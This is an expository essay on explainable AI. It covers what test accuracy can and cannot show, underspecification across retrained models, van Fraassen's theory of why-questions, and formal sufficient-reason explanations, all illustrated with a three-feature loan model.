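# Which questions about a model's decisions can be answered formally

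## What test accuracy measures and what it leaves open

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of classes, such as loan applications into "approve" and "refuse", or photographs by what they show. Most classifiers now come from machine learning. Nobody writes the rule by hand; instead, a training procedure searches a large family of possible rules for one that fits past examples. People who use such a rule, or have to live with its decisions, usually want to know how often it is right and why it decided as it did. There are good statistical methods for answering the first question. The second has led to a research field, known as explainable AI or interpretability, in which some researchers try to define why-questions so exactly that a computation or a proof can settle them.

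### Accuracy as an estimate

A classifier is a function h that takes a list of features, the values that describe a case, and returns a decision. To find out how often h is right, developers set aside some of their data before training. After training, they calculate the held-out accuracy, which is the share of these cases for which h returns the true label. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this split of the data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

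Held-out accuracy estimates how often h will be right on new cases from the same source. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for the estimate to be sound. The test data must be independent of the model, the test cases must be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and there must be enough of them.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, shows how many are enough. Score each test case 1 if h gets it right and 0 if not, so that accuracy is the average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1. In the form found in Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the inequality bounds the chance that this average misses the true value by ε or more:

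P(|observed − true| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Call the right-hand side δ and solve for the margin:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. With n = 10,000 the margin is 0.0136, so 10,000 independent test cases estimate the accuracy to within about 1.4 percentage points. With 1,000 cases the margin is 4.3 points. The formula doesn't depend on the classifier's internals, so it holds for a rule with three features and for a network with billions of parameters.

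The independence condition is easier to break than it looks. In an example from Seldin's textbook, a team tests one kind of classifier, dislikes the result, then trains a neural network and keeps it because it scores better on the same test set. The team has now used the test data to choose the model, so the network's score is a biased estimate, even if the team still calls the data a test set.

Even if all three conditions hold, accuracy is a sound measurement of only one quantity. Freiesleben and Zezulka write any further inference as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M supports the inference I only together with additional assumptions A. A model small enough to write out in full makes it easiest to see what A would have to contain for a why-question.

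### Two loan models with the same score

A lender decides on three yes-or-no features: x1, a steady job; x2, a guarantor; x3, a good credit record. The loan model approves anyone who has both a steady job and a guarantor, or who has a good credit record. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", this is

f = (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ x3

An applicant has a steady job but no guarantor and no good record, so her input is (1,0,0). The model refuses her, and she asks whether a guarantor would have helped. Under f the answer is yes, since f(1,1,0) = 1.

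A rival model, g = x3, depends on the credit record alone. It also refuses her, but under g a guarantor would have made no difference. Could the lender's test data show which of the two models is in use? Suppose everyone in the data who has a guarantor also has a good credit record, perhaps because guarantors in that town sign only for people who pay their bills.

| Steady job (x1) | Guarantor (x2) | Good record (x3) | f | g | In the test data? |
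|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse | refuse | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse | refuse | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse | refuse | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | **approve** | **refuse** | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | approve | approve | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve | approve | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | approve | approve | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve | approve | yes |

The functions f and g differ on one input out of eight, and that input never occurs, so they have exactly the same held-out accuracy, whatever the true labels are. Ten million test cases from the same source would shrink the margin of error to about 0.04 points, but f and g would still have the same accuracy.

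The problem remains even if the data includes some applicants of the type (1,1,0). Suppose they make up a share p of all applicants, and a share q of them would repay. On this group, f is right with probability q and g with probability 1 − q, so the models' true accuracies differ by p(2q − 1). If p is 1% and q is 0.6, the difference is 0.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error for 10,000 test cases. If q is 0.5, the accuracies are equal, although the models disagree about every applicant in this group. Someone with both models could find about 100 disagreements by running them on the same 10,000 cases, but the lender can't make this comparison because it has only one model and its score.

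Accuracy therefore cannot settle the applicant's question, because she asked about a change to her input and the test set contains only unchanged inputs. Concluding from the score that "a guarantor would have helped" requires assuming that the model is f and not g, which is more or less what she wanted to find out.

The difference can matter legally. US rules on credit refusals, discussed in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), require that the reasons a lender discloses for a scored decision "relate only to those factors actually scored". A letter that cites the missing guarantor may be correct if the lender uses f, but is false if the lender uses g.

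Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes an image classifier trained on a collection in which the only orange objects are basketballs. The classifier may learn to label anything orange a basketball. Its accuracy on held-out pictures from that collection stays high because they contain no other orange objects, such as pumpkins. Lipton points out that the usual metrics use only predictions and true labels. Two models that make the same predictions on the test set therefore get the same score, however much they differ on other inputs.

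### One hundred BERTs, and what came after

This matters in practice because training does not reliably produce the same model each time. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave the best-known early evidence of this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They further trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the training examples. On held-out sentence pairs from the same source, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two models agreed on an average of 93.1% of the labels.

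McCoy and his co-authors then tried sentence pairs designed so that a shortcut would fail. The shortcut is to treat a sentence as implied whenever all its words occur in the other one. By this rule, "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", which is wrong. On swaps like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The shortcut corresponds to g, and the swapped sentences correspond to the applicants of type (1,1,0).

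*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the same 100 models. One group used syntax with some success, and the other relied on something close to a bag of words, meaning which words occur regardless of their order. The paper also cites a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss surface, which is the training error as a function of the model's weights. The spread therefore looks more like two different solutions that training can reach than like noise around one.

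The usual name for this phenomenon, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training pipeline is underspecified if, with the same data and type of model, it can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data. The paper reports cases in medical imaging, object recognition and language. In the language case, 100 BERT models rated how similar two sentences are, and their ratings matched human ones about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. The models were also tested on whether they rated sentences about a profession as closer to "a woman" than to "a man". The correlation between this tendency and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the model. A buyer who compared only the test scores could not have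 told which models had the stronger correlation.

Yang and Park (2026) found the same effect in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small language-model-style networks on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, changing only the random seed. The networks' final training losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then taught each network a new task, computing angles between cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On angles that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Picking the network with the lowest loss would hardly have helped, since only 2 of the 27 networks with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalized best.

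They also trained a poor network to copy a good one's internal representation, and the poor network's accuracy on the mixed angles rose from the floor to nearly 0.3. Training it to imitate the good one's outputs on ordinary data produced no comparable improvement. This is a toy setting, but the result is fairly direct evidence that the difference between the networks came from something their outputs on ordinary data did not reveal.

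The models in these studies disagree on unusual inputs. The refused applicant's problem is slightly different, because f and g give her the same decision on different grounds. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in trained networks. (The "Rashomon effect" is the existence of many about equally good models for one task, named after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of a crime.) They trained pools of 100 networks on five datasets, kept those close to the best accuracy, and compared pairs that put the same input in the same class. For each pair, they used methods that score each feature's contribution to the output and checked how many of the top-ranked features the two networks shared. Networks with different starting weights generally shared fewer than networks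 that had only seen the data in a different order, though the contrast was weak on images. They warn that low overlap doesn't prove that two networks work differently inside. Different scoring methods can also give conflicting results for the same network, so this evidence is only suggestive.

If one model refuses a loan that an equally accurate one would grant, the applicant has grounds for complaint. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for this problem, which may be less severe in practice than the phrase implies. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used records of about 17,500 prison releases in Catalonia to build many models of reoffending with similar accuracy but different coefficients. These models could agree about individual prisoners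 substantially more often than in the theoretical worst case. Larger models may also disagree less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger language models trained from different seeds grow more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never do.

That is reassuring for anyone who fears an arbitrary outcome, but it helps little in finding the reason for a decision, because both studies compare outputs, and f and g give the same output for every applicant in the lender's files.

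### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an account of how a model reaches its outputs should count as an evaluation of the model, alongside its scores. To qualify, the account must be falsifiable, so that some test or intervention could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, with the same mechanism appearing across runs and under small disturbances. It must also make predictions about inputs that nobody has tried yet.

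Their main example has the same structure as the loan case. A system that translates English into Spanish has to give "the doctor" a grammatical gender. Suppose that in its training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and that researchers find a neuron whose activity makes the output masculine. If the neuron responds to doctors, the system is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias. But the neuron may instead respond to men, and then the system is only expressing a gender that the sentence already contains. Both descriptions fit all of the training data, so only a sentence about a female doctor, or about a man who is not a doctor, can show which one is right.

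An interpretation can thus be just as underdetermined as a score, and for the same reason. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this. They grade four common families of interpretation methods against their three requirements and find that none meets all three; attention maps, which display how strongly a model weights each part of its input, meet none. Their proposal therefore depends on better methods. It also seems to require exact definitions, because a claim like "the guarantor mattered" can't fail a test until someone has defined what it means.

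### Local and global questions

A precise question also specifies its scope. A local question is about one decision, such as why f refused (1,0,0) rather than approving it, and whether a guarantor would have changed that. A global question is about the model's behaviour over all inputs, for example whether a guarantor ever makes a difference or whether a good credit record always suffices. In the translation example, a trustworthy reading of the neuron would expose bias in a single sentence, whereas behavioural testing needs a set of sentences to reveal a pattern.

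Global answers about a model and answers about a single applicant do not always carry over to each other. Under f, guarantors matter, but only to applicants with a steady job and no good record. Someone with neither, (0,0,0), would gain nothing from a guarantor. The same is true under g, so this fact does not show which model the lender runs. A global answer that holds without exception has to cover every possible input. There are eight for f and more than a billion for a model with thirty yes-or-no features.

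Held-out accuracy is an average over the inputs that occur in the data, weighted by how often they occur, so it is neither local nor global in this sense. The combination (1,1,0) never occurs in the lender's data and so has no effect on accuracy, but it counts as much as any other input for a global question.

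## What a why-question about a decision asks

A question about a single decision can still be unclear. When the refused applicant asks "why did you refuse me?", several answers are correct, depending on what she is comparing her refusal with and what sort of reason she wants. Philosophers of science studied this problem long before classifiers needed explaining, and one of the most influential analyses is in Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980).

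### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

Van Fraassen identifies a why-question with a triple:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

A why-question has three parts. The topic, P, is the fact that puzzles the asker. The contrast class, X, is a set of alternatives that includes P. The relevance relation, R, determines what kind of thing counts as a reason. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is correct only if P and A are true, everything else in X is false, and A stands in relation R to P and X.

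His best-known example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" As Wesley Salmon explains in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, the asker may wonder why Adam ate it and not Eve, why he ate it rather than throwing it away, or why he ate an apple and not a pear. The same question needs a different answer in each case because the contrast class differs.

Let P be the lender's refusal of the applicant with input (1,0,0), who has a steady job but no guarantor and no good credit record. For the moment, let R admit only feature values that affect the model's output. Here are four contrasts the applicant might have in mind, with the answers under the loan model f = (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ x3 and under its rival g = x3.

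| What she may mean | Answer if the lender uses f | Answer if the lender uses g |
|---|---|---|
| Why refuse me rather than approve me? | She has neither a guarantor nor a good record; either would have been enough | She has no good record |
| Why refuse me but approve my neighbour, (1,1,0)? | He has a guarantor | None: g refuses him too |
| Why refuse me but approve my cousin, (0,0,1)? | The cousin has a good record | The cousin has a good record |
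| Why refuse me now but approve me last year, when I was (1,0,1)? | She has lost her good record | She has lost her good record |

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Tim Miller surveyed research on how people explain things to one another and argued that nearly all everyday why-questions are contrastive in this way. He calls the actual outcome the fact and the alternative the foil. He follows the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber in distinguishing comparisons between two properties of one object, between two objects, and between one object at two times. The table has examples of all three. Van Bouwel and Weber, however, think that some why-questions have no foil and are only about how a fact came about.

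A good contrastive answer cites something that differs between fact and foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, "because she was hot" doesn't help, since being hot explains both. Similarly, the missing guarantor helps answer the applicant's plain question, but it can't explain why the lender treated her differently from her cousin, who has no guarantor either.

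Contrasts usually make explaining easier. Miller imagines a classifier that sorts arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. To explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider", one only needs to say that the animal has six legs. A full explanation of the label would also have to distinguish beetles from bees and flies. Contrasts help less with a loan model that has two outcomes, because the only alternative to refusing is approving. Miller reports the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that answering "why P rather than not-P?" means giving all the causes of P. The first row of the table therefore has the longest answer under f, which has two routes to approval, and she qualifies under neither.

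Some why-questions should be rejected rather than answered. For van Fraassen, a why-question arises in a context only if the background knowledge implies that the topic is true and the other members of the contrast class are false. That knowledge must also leave open that some true proposition is relevant in the way the question requires. *The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani 2016) recounts his example of paresis, a disease that affects a small share of people with untreated syphilis. If John has paresis and his brothers don't, we can explain the difference by the fact that only he had syphilis. We can't explain why he has it and other people with untreated syphilis don't, because there is no answer in medicine.

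The loan applicant might likewise ask why the lender refused her but approved someone with exactly the same three features. The answer can't be a difference in features, because f always returns the same output for the same input. If the approval really happened, something besides f, perhaps a loan officer, took part in the decision. Similarly, if the lender's model did approve the neighbour, the lender is not using g. Someone who identifies the false presupposition in a question can therefore learn something about the model from it.

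Fixing the contrast still leaves the relevance relation R open. Van Fraassen gives the example of a warped conductor in a power station. Someone who asks why it warped may want to know the events that led up to the warping, the standing conditions, such as a magnetic field, that let those events warp it, or even the function the warping serves. Cani repeats an older example in which a doctor explains a fatal car crash by haemorrhage, a patrolman by negligent driving and a mechanic by mechanical failure, and all three may be right.

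The applicant could be asking which of her features the model's decision depended on, which past loans led the training procedure to this rule, or what the lender hopes to gain by using it. She might also be asking what went wrong in her life to leave her without a good record, which is a question about the world rather than the model.

### Can anything explain anything?

Van Fraassen's definition has a hole in it, and for several years after the book came out even Salmon, who had studied it with some care, did not notice. The hole came to light in a conversation with Philip Kitcher, and the two published the objection as *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (Kitcher and Salmon, 1987). The definition puts no restriction on R. In logic a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, so anyone can take a true statement A and stipulate

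R = { ⟨A, ⟨P, X⟩⟩ }

If the relevance relation is defined to hold only between a fact A and the question at hand, then A is relevant by definition, and "because A" is an answer. For example, if a loan application arrived on a Tuesday, the lender could truthfully write that it refused the applicant because the application arrived on a Tuesday.

Salmon's own example is less artificial. The question is why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on some other day that year or later. Let R be astral influence, and let A describe the positions of the stars and planets at Kennedy's birth. As an answer, A meets all of van Fraassen's criteria for grading answers. Astronomical records make A practically certain. Given a suitably ingenious astrological theory, A makes death on that day much more probable than death on the other days. No rival answer does better, because according to the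 same theory nothing matters more than the sky at a person's birth.

Kitcher and Salmon present van Fraassen with a dilemma. If the relevance relation R is unrestricted, any truth can count as explaining any other. If he restricts it, he has to admit that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting what we observe, which contradicts his philosophy of science.

Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, build on work by Alan Richardson and reply that van Fraassen's account already included the restriction. Van Fraassen writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science first limits the candidate factors, and the asker's interests then select among them. Accepted science excludes astral influence, so we should reject the astrological question rather than grade answers to it. Cani adds that the same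 restriction excludes relations made up of a single pair. Lloyd and Anderson also accept the consequence that people with no scientific grounds for ruling out astrology ought not to reject the question.

Salmon knew about the sentence on scientific relevance but objected that nothing in the formal definition corresponds to it. The reply does seem to save van Fraassen from the charge that any answer can count as an explanation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* calls the resulting theory "rather deflationary", because what counts as relevant depends on whatever science currently accepts. The theory gives no guidance when scientists agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains anything. A defender can answer that no more ambitious theory is possible.

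That kind of disagreement is normal for trained models. Accepted science excludes astrology, but it does not determine what "the guarantor mattered" means. It could mean that adding a guarantor would have reversed the decision, that guarantors raise the approval rate on average, or that some internal part of the model responds to them. A lender cannot choose between these meanings just by appealing to accepted practice, because there are several accepted practices.

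Unlike most things that scientists explain, a model is a function f, so we can write R as a condition on how the output of f varies with its inputs. Anyone who can run f can then check whether A meets the condition. "It was Tuesday" fails every such condition because the date is not an input.

People still have to choose R, and they will choose it according to their interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes between interests determining which question we ask and interests determining whether a given answer explains, once the question is completely specified. The first is harmless, and even the strictest traditional theories of explanation can allow for it. Only the second is a problem, and it doesn't arise when R is written as a condition on f.

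### What a checkable question has to specify

Van Fraassen's topic, contrast class and relevance relation R supply most of what a why-question needs to be answered formally. The person asking must name the model and the input, which together give the topic, and say whether the contrast is with another output, another applicant or another time. They must also state R as a condition that a computation or proof can test.

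A why-question must also specify which alternative inputs count as possible, which van Fraassen's triple leaves implicit. In the lender's past data, everyone with a guarantor also had a good credit record, so the combination (1,1,0) never occurs. If all eight inputs count, either a guarantor or a good record would have changed the applicant's result. If only combinations found in the data count, a guarantor alone is no longer a possible change for her, which leaves only the good record. Neither choice is wrong, but an explanation is ambiguous if it doesn't specify which one was made.

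With everything filled in, the applicant's question might become: "Which single features of (1,0,0), changed while the others stay the same, would make f approve, if all eight inputs are allowed?" Three evaluations settle it:

f(0,0,0) = 0, f(1,1,0) = 1, f(1,0,1) = 1

The answer is the guarantor and the credit record, and any answer that names the job is wrong. This question is narrower than "why did you refuse me?", and the applicant may have meant something else when she asked that, but answers to the narrower question can be judged right or wrong.

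### Lists of questions people ask

Another way to make "why" more precise is to collect and sort the questions that people want answered. Miller sorts them into three classes, drawing on the ladder of causation, Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's ranking of causal questions by the reasoning they require. What-questions, such as "what happened?", require only associations, which let us infer unobserved events from observed ones. How-questions, in which Miller includes what-if questions, require interventions, where we simulate a change and see whether the event still happens. Why-questions require counterfactuals, where we undo what happened and simulate alternatives.

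This ranking fits questions about the world better than questions about a model. To say what would have happened to a patient without a certain drug, we have to infer the patient's hidden circumstances and hold them fixed. The loan model uses only its three inputs, so it has no hidden circumstances. "What happens if we give her a guarantor?" and "What would have happened if she had had one?" require the same calculation, f(1,1,0). For a deterministic model with known inputs, questions on the upper two rungs of the ladder are more or less equivalent.

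Liao, Gruen and Miller (Sarah Miller, of IBM) sorted questions by what users want to know in *Questioning the AI* (2020). They used surveys of the field to list the kinds of explanation that existing algorithms could produce, and matched these to question types from earlier research on context-aware software. They then added questions about data, output and performance, which gave nine categories. To test the list, they interviewed 20 designers and user-experience practitioners who worked on AI products at IBM. The participants first recalled questions their users asked and then went through the categories on cards.

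The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 as too specific to one product. They identified five new forms of question in the remaining 24, including questions about how the system changes over time and what its terms mean. The nine categories are listed below, each with a version for the applicant and its nearest formal counterpart.

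| Category | The applicant's version | Nearest formal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What data did the lender train the model on? | None in f; the lender's records answer it |
| Output | What can I do with this result? | None |
| Performance | How often is the model right? | Held-out accuracy |
| How | What rule does it follow in general? | The formula for f, or a simpler approximation |
| Why | Why did it refuse me? | Several, until someone fixes X and R |
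| Why not | Why didn't it approve me? | Features whose change leads to approval |
| What if | What if I had a guarantor? | The value f(1,1,0) |
| How to be that | What is the least I must change to get approval? | The nearest input that f approves |
| How to still be this | What could change and leave me refused? | The features left free once the others fix the decision |

The applicant's job is an example of the last category. It is free because the model would still refuse her if she lost it. The lack of a guarantor and the lack of a good record are together enough for the refusal. Formal query languages can express many of the questions in the lower half of the table.

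The practitioners ranked the need to understand a particular decision near the top, and users of every product in the study had asked about such decisions. Users typically asked after a surprising result, when a foil is easiest to find because it is the result they had expected. The available tools disappointed the practitioners because they answered "why" but not "why not". One participant had used LIME, a popular method that scores the features behind a single prediction, on a product that forecast clothing sales. LIME could show that a pair of trousers would sell badly because of the boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would have done better.

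The same practitioners ranked the what-if and how-to-be categories low, and the interviews turned up only three user questions of that kind, even though the complaint about the trousers is a what-if question. Liao and colleagues point out that few commercial products offered such explanations and that people may not ask for what they have never seen. The interviewees were also designers at a single company, not end users. The rankings are therefore weak evidence about demand, but the gap between "why" and "why not" seems well supported, because it follows from what the tools compute. A list of scores for the features of (1,0,0) doesn't include the value of f at any other input, even if the method ran the model on many other inputs to get the scores.

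A third approach grades an explanation by the number of questions it answers. Francesco Sovrano and Fabio Vitali, in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2023), start from the philosopher Peter Achinstein's view that to explain is to answer a question with the intention of making something understandable. They use language models to estimate how well a text answers a standard set of questions, such as why, how and what for, about the topics it covers. This measures coverage, but it has a weakness that Salmon found in Achinstein's theory. On that theory, "the reason Nero fiddled is that he was happy" explains the fiddling if it is correct, and Salmon objects that we still need to know which relation between happiness and fiddling would make it correct. Similarly, because the score is computed from the text, a refusal letter that cites the missing guarantor gets the same score under f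 and g, though the letter is true only under f.

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) is meant for people who commission or assess systems. Its premise is that existing transparency standards are too general to specify what a system must be able to explain. The scoresheet draws on the needs of different stakeholders and records what a particular application offers them, so a buyer could require in advance that a system answer "why not" questions. Checking whether the system's answers are true requires a separate test.

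The four schemes overlap most on "why", the least precise of their questions. They also use the same words differently. "How" means an intervention for Miller and the model's general rule in the question bank, so two vendors could both claim to answer "how" with products that have nothing in common. Questions that mention a change or its absence have the clearest formal counterparts, because they supply a contrast and most of a relevance relation. "What can I do with this result?" has no formal counterpart, although it was among users' most frequent questions about output.

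### Explanations as statistics of a function

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, approach the problem from the side of the answers. A statistic, such as a mean, reduces a complicated object to a few numbers. Usually the object is a dataset or a probability distribution. They propose that an explanation of a model is a statistic whose object is a function. It takes the model f, a distribution D of inputs and possibly one particular input x, and returns a short list of k numbers:

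F(f, D, x) ∈ ℝᵏ

The definition is deliberately broad. It covers feature scores like those LIME produces, the slope of f at a point, and the nearest input that f classifies differently. It also covers the error rate on new cases, which held-out accuracy estimates, so this error rate is formally the same kind of object as an explanation.

A definition this broad has the same problem as van Fraassen's unrestricted R, because any recipe for turning a model into numbers qualifies, including useless ones. Bordt and colleagues accept this, but say that a statistic has an interpretation only if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. Nobody can strictly prove that relationship, because the intuitive concept is informal, but there are good ways to argue for it. Several independent attempts to define a concept may turn out to be equivalent, as happened with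 computability in the 1930s. Or one can list the properties that any definition should have and show that only one candidate has them all.

By this standard, a counterfactual explanation does well because it answers "what would need to change to get a different prediction?" and clearly covers only one case. Feature scores do badly. They are meant to show which features are important for a prediction, but different methods give very different scores for the same prediction. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the methods can't all formalise the same concept.

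That much is right, but each method may still have an interpretation. "Important" may cover several concepts, and each score may correctly answer a narrower question that the method's inventors never wrote down. If so, the problem lies at least partly in the original question. Either way, researchers should state which question a score answers before publishing it.

Even a good interpretation leaves choices open. The "nearest" input, for example, depends on how one measures distance. If every feature counts equally, (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) are both one step from the applicant's input, and the statistic doesn't determine which to use. A good interpretation also doesn't prevent misreading. Bordt and colleagues give the example of the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis under test is true. Despite a century of textbooks, researchers regularly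 misread it as the probability that the hypothesis is true. Bordt and colleagues think many explanations of models will also need a trained reader.

### How much depends on the audience

This makes the formal approach look misguided to some researchers. If explanations exist to make people understand, a number that only a statistician can use is not an explanation for the applicant. Miller argues that explaining is a social process in which the explainer picks one or two causes out of very many to suit what the other person already believes. In his terms, giving someone a complete causal chain is attribution but not yet explanation. Liao and colleagues likewise say that how well an explanation works depends on who receives it. Their interviews suggest that needs vary with the user's role and knowledge, the stakes, the type of data and the moment of use.

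In one example from the interviews, a supply-chain manager needs to know why the system predicts a late delivery because the reason determines what to do next. The manager can't do anything about the weather, but a phone call may fix a smaller problem. Doctors disliked explanations that amounted to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it" and wanted the medical evidence. Practitioners ranked even accuracy near the bottom, although its interpretation is as clear as that of any statistic. Some thought the figures meant little to lay users, and some doubted that they would hold up on real data.

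All this shows that a formally correct answer can be useless, but not that usefulness could replace correctness. Miller mentions that an explainer who wants to win people's trust may do better with a less likely explanation that convinces them. A lender could follow that advice by citing whatever reason applicants find easiest to accept, but this would repeat the fault of the Tuesday letter in a more polite form. The audience's needs determine which contrast and relevance relation to use and which true answers to pass on, while the truth of an answer depends on f.

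The division is not exact. Some questions, such as "should I trust this model?", depend so heavily on the asker's purposes that no condition on f alone could replace them. When an answer has several parts, someone also has to choose which to mention first. Under f, a guarantor and a good credit record would have helped the applicant equally. She may be able to find a guarantor by next week, while repairing a credit record can take years, but neither fact is in the model.

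## Which features were enough for the decision

For the refused applicant, (1,0,0), having neither a guarantor nor a good record is enough for the refusal, with or without a job. Much of the formal work on why-questions starts from this idea because it requires only the model, the input and a choice of which inputs count as possible.

### Sufficient reasons

Let v be the input to explain and S a set of features. S is a sufficient reason for the decision f(v) if every input that agrees with v on S gets the same decision:

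for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, since only v agrees with v on every feature, so the definition also needs to require that the set be small. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) distinguishes two such requirements. A sufficient reason is subset-minimal if no proper subset of it is sufficient, and it is smallest if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. Every smallest sufficient reason is subset-minimal, but the converse does not always hold. From here on, "minimal" means subset-minimal.

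For the refused applicant, {x2, x3} is sufficient. The inputs that share her x2 = 0 and x3 = 0 are (0,0,0) and (1,0,0), and f refuses both. Any set that leaves out x2 fails because f approves (1,1,0), and any set that leaves out x3 fails because f approves (1,0,1). So {x2, x3} is her only minimal reason. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the same function and input as its running example and reaches the same answer.

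Other applicants have more than one minimal reason:

| Applicant | Decision | Minimal sufficient reasons | Features in every reason | Features in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | refuse | {x2, x3} | x2, x3 | x2, x3 |
| (0,0,0) | refuse | {x1, x3} and {x2, x3} | x3 | x1, x2, x3 |
| (1,1,1) | approve | {x3} and {x1, x2} | none | x1, x2, x3 |

A feature is necessary for a decision if it is in every minimal reason, and relevant if it is in at least one. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) prove in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* that, with yes-or-no features, changing only one necessary feature always reverses the decision. This does not hold for every relevant feature. The guarantor is relevant for (0,0,0), but giving this applicant a guarantor would not change the decision.

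Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" only when a decision has a single minimal reason. The lender can say that it refused applicant (1,0,0) because she has neither a guarantor nor a good record. The decision on (1,1,1) has two minimal reasons, so the lender would have to give what Darwiche and Hirth call the complete reason, which joins the minimal ones with "or": a good record, or a job and a guarantor.

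### Prime implicants and abduction

Minimal sufficient reasons are also commonly called prime implicant explanations and abductive explanations (AXps), names that come from two older lines of work. An implicant of a yes-or-no function is a combination of input values that guarantees the output 1. It is prime if no part of it gives the same guarantee. The philosopher W. V. Quine studied prime implicants in 1952 as a way to simplify logical formulas, and engineers later used them to simplify circuits.

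The loan model has two prime implicants for approval, "job and guarantor" and "good record", and two for refusal, "no job and no record" and "no guarantor and no record". *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) describes being a prime implicant as a global property of the classifier. To explain a single decision, a prime implicant must also be true of the applicant. The refused applicant has a job, so only "no guarantor and no record" explains her refusal.

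Abduction, a term from the philosopher C. S. Peirce, means reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. In logic, this means finding a minimal set of hypotheses that is consistent with a background theory and, together with that theory, entails the observation. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) treats the applicant's feature values as the hypotheses, a logical encoding of the model as the theory, and the decision as the observation.

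Two teams independently brought these ideas to machine learning in 2018. Shih, Choi and Darwiche started from prime implicants in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, while Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva started from abduction in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. The results are equivalent for yes-or-no classifiers. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) prefers abduction because it is more general. For a model that outputs a number, for example, "the same decision" can mean an output within a chosen margin of the original.

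### Finding one reason

Suppose we have a checker that takes a set S and determines whether S is sufficient. It does this by looking for a counterexample, an input that agrees with v on S but gets a different decision. The usual way to find one minimal reason is then to start with all the features and try to delete them one at a time. If the checker finds no counterexample to the remaining set, the feature goes; otherwise it stays. For the refused applicant, the run looks like this:

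| Feature to delete | Set to check | Counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | {x2, x3} | none | delete x1 |
| x2 | {x3} | (1,1,0) | keep x2 |
| x3 | {x2} | (1,0,1) | keep x3 |

One pass is enough because sufficiency is monotone, meaning that a sufficient set remains sufficient when we add features to it. If a set fails, all its subsets fail too, so a feature that we couldn't remove early in the run can't become removable later. With thirty features, the procedure calls the checker thirty times, although there are more than a billion subsets. The difficulty of each call depends on the type of model.

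The order of deletion can affect the result. For the approved applicant (1,1,1), trying to delete x1 first leads to {x3}, while trying to delete x3 first leads to {x1, x2}. Only {x3} is a smallest reason, and the procedure doesn't guarantee finding it. A method described in Marques-Silva's 2022 survey does guarantee finding a smallest reason. It keeps a list of counterexamples, and a sufficient set must contain at least one of the features changed in each. The method picks a smallest set that meets this condition and checks whether it is sufficient. If the check finds a new counterexample, the method adds it to the list and repeats until there are none.

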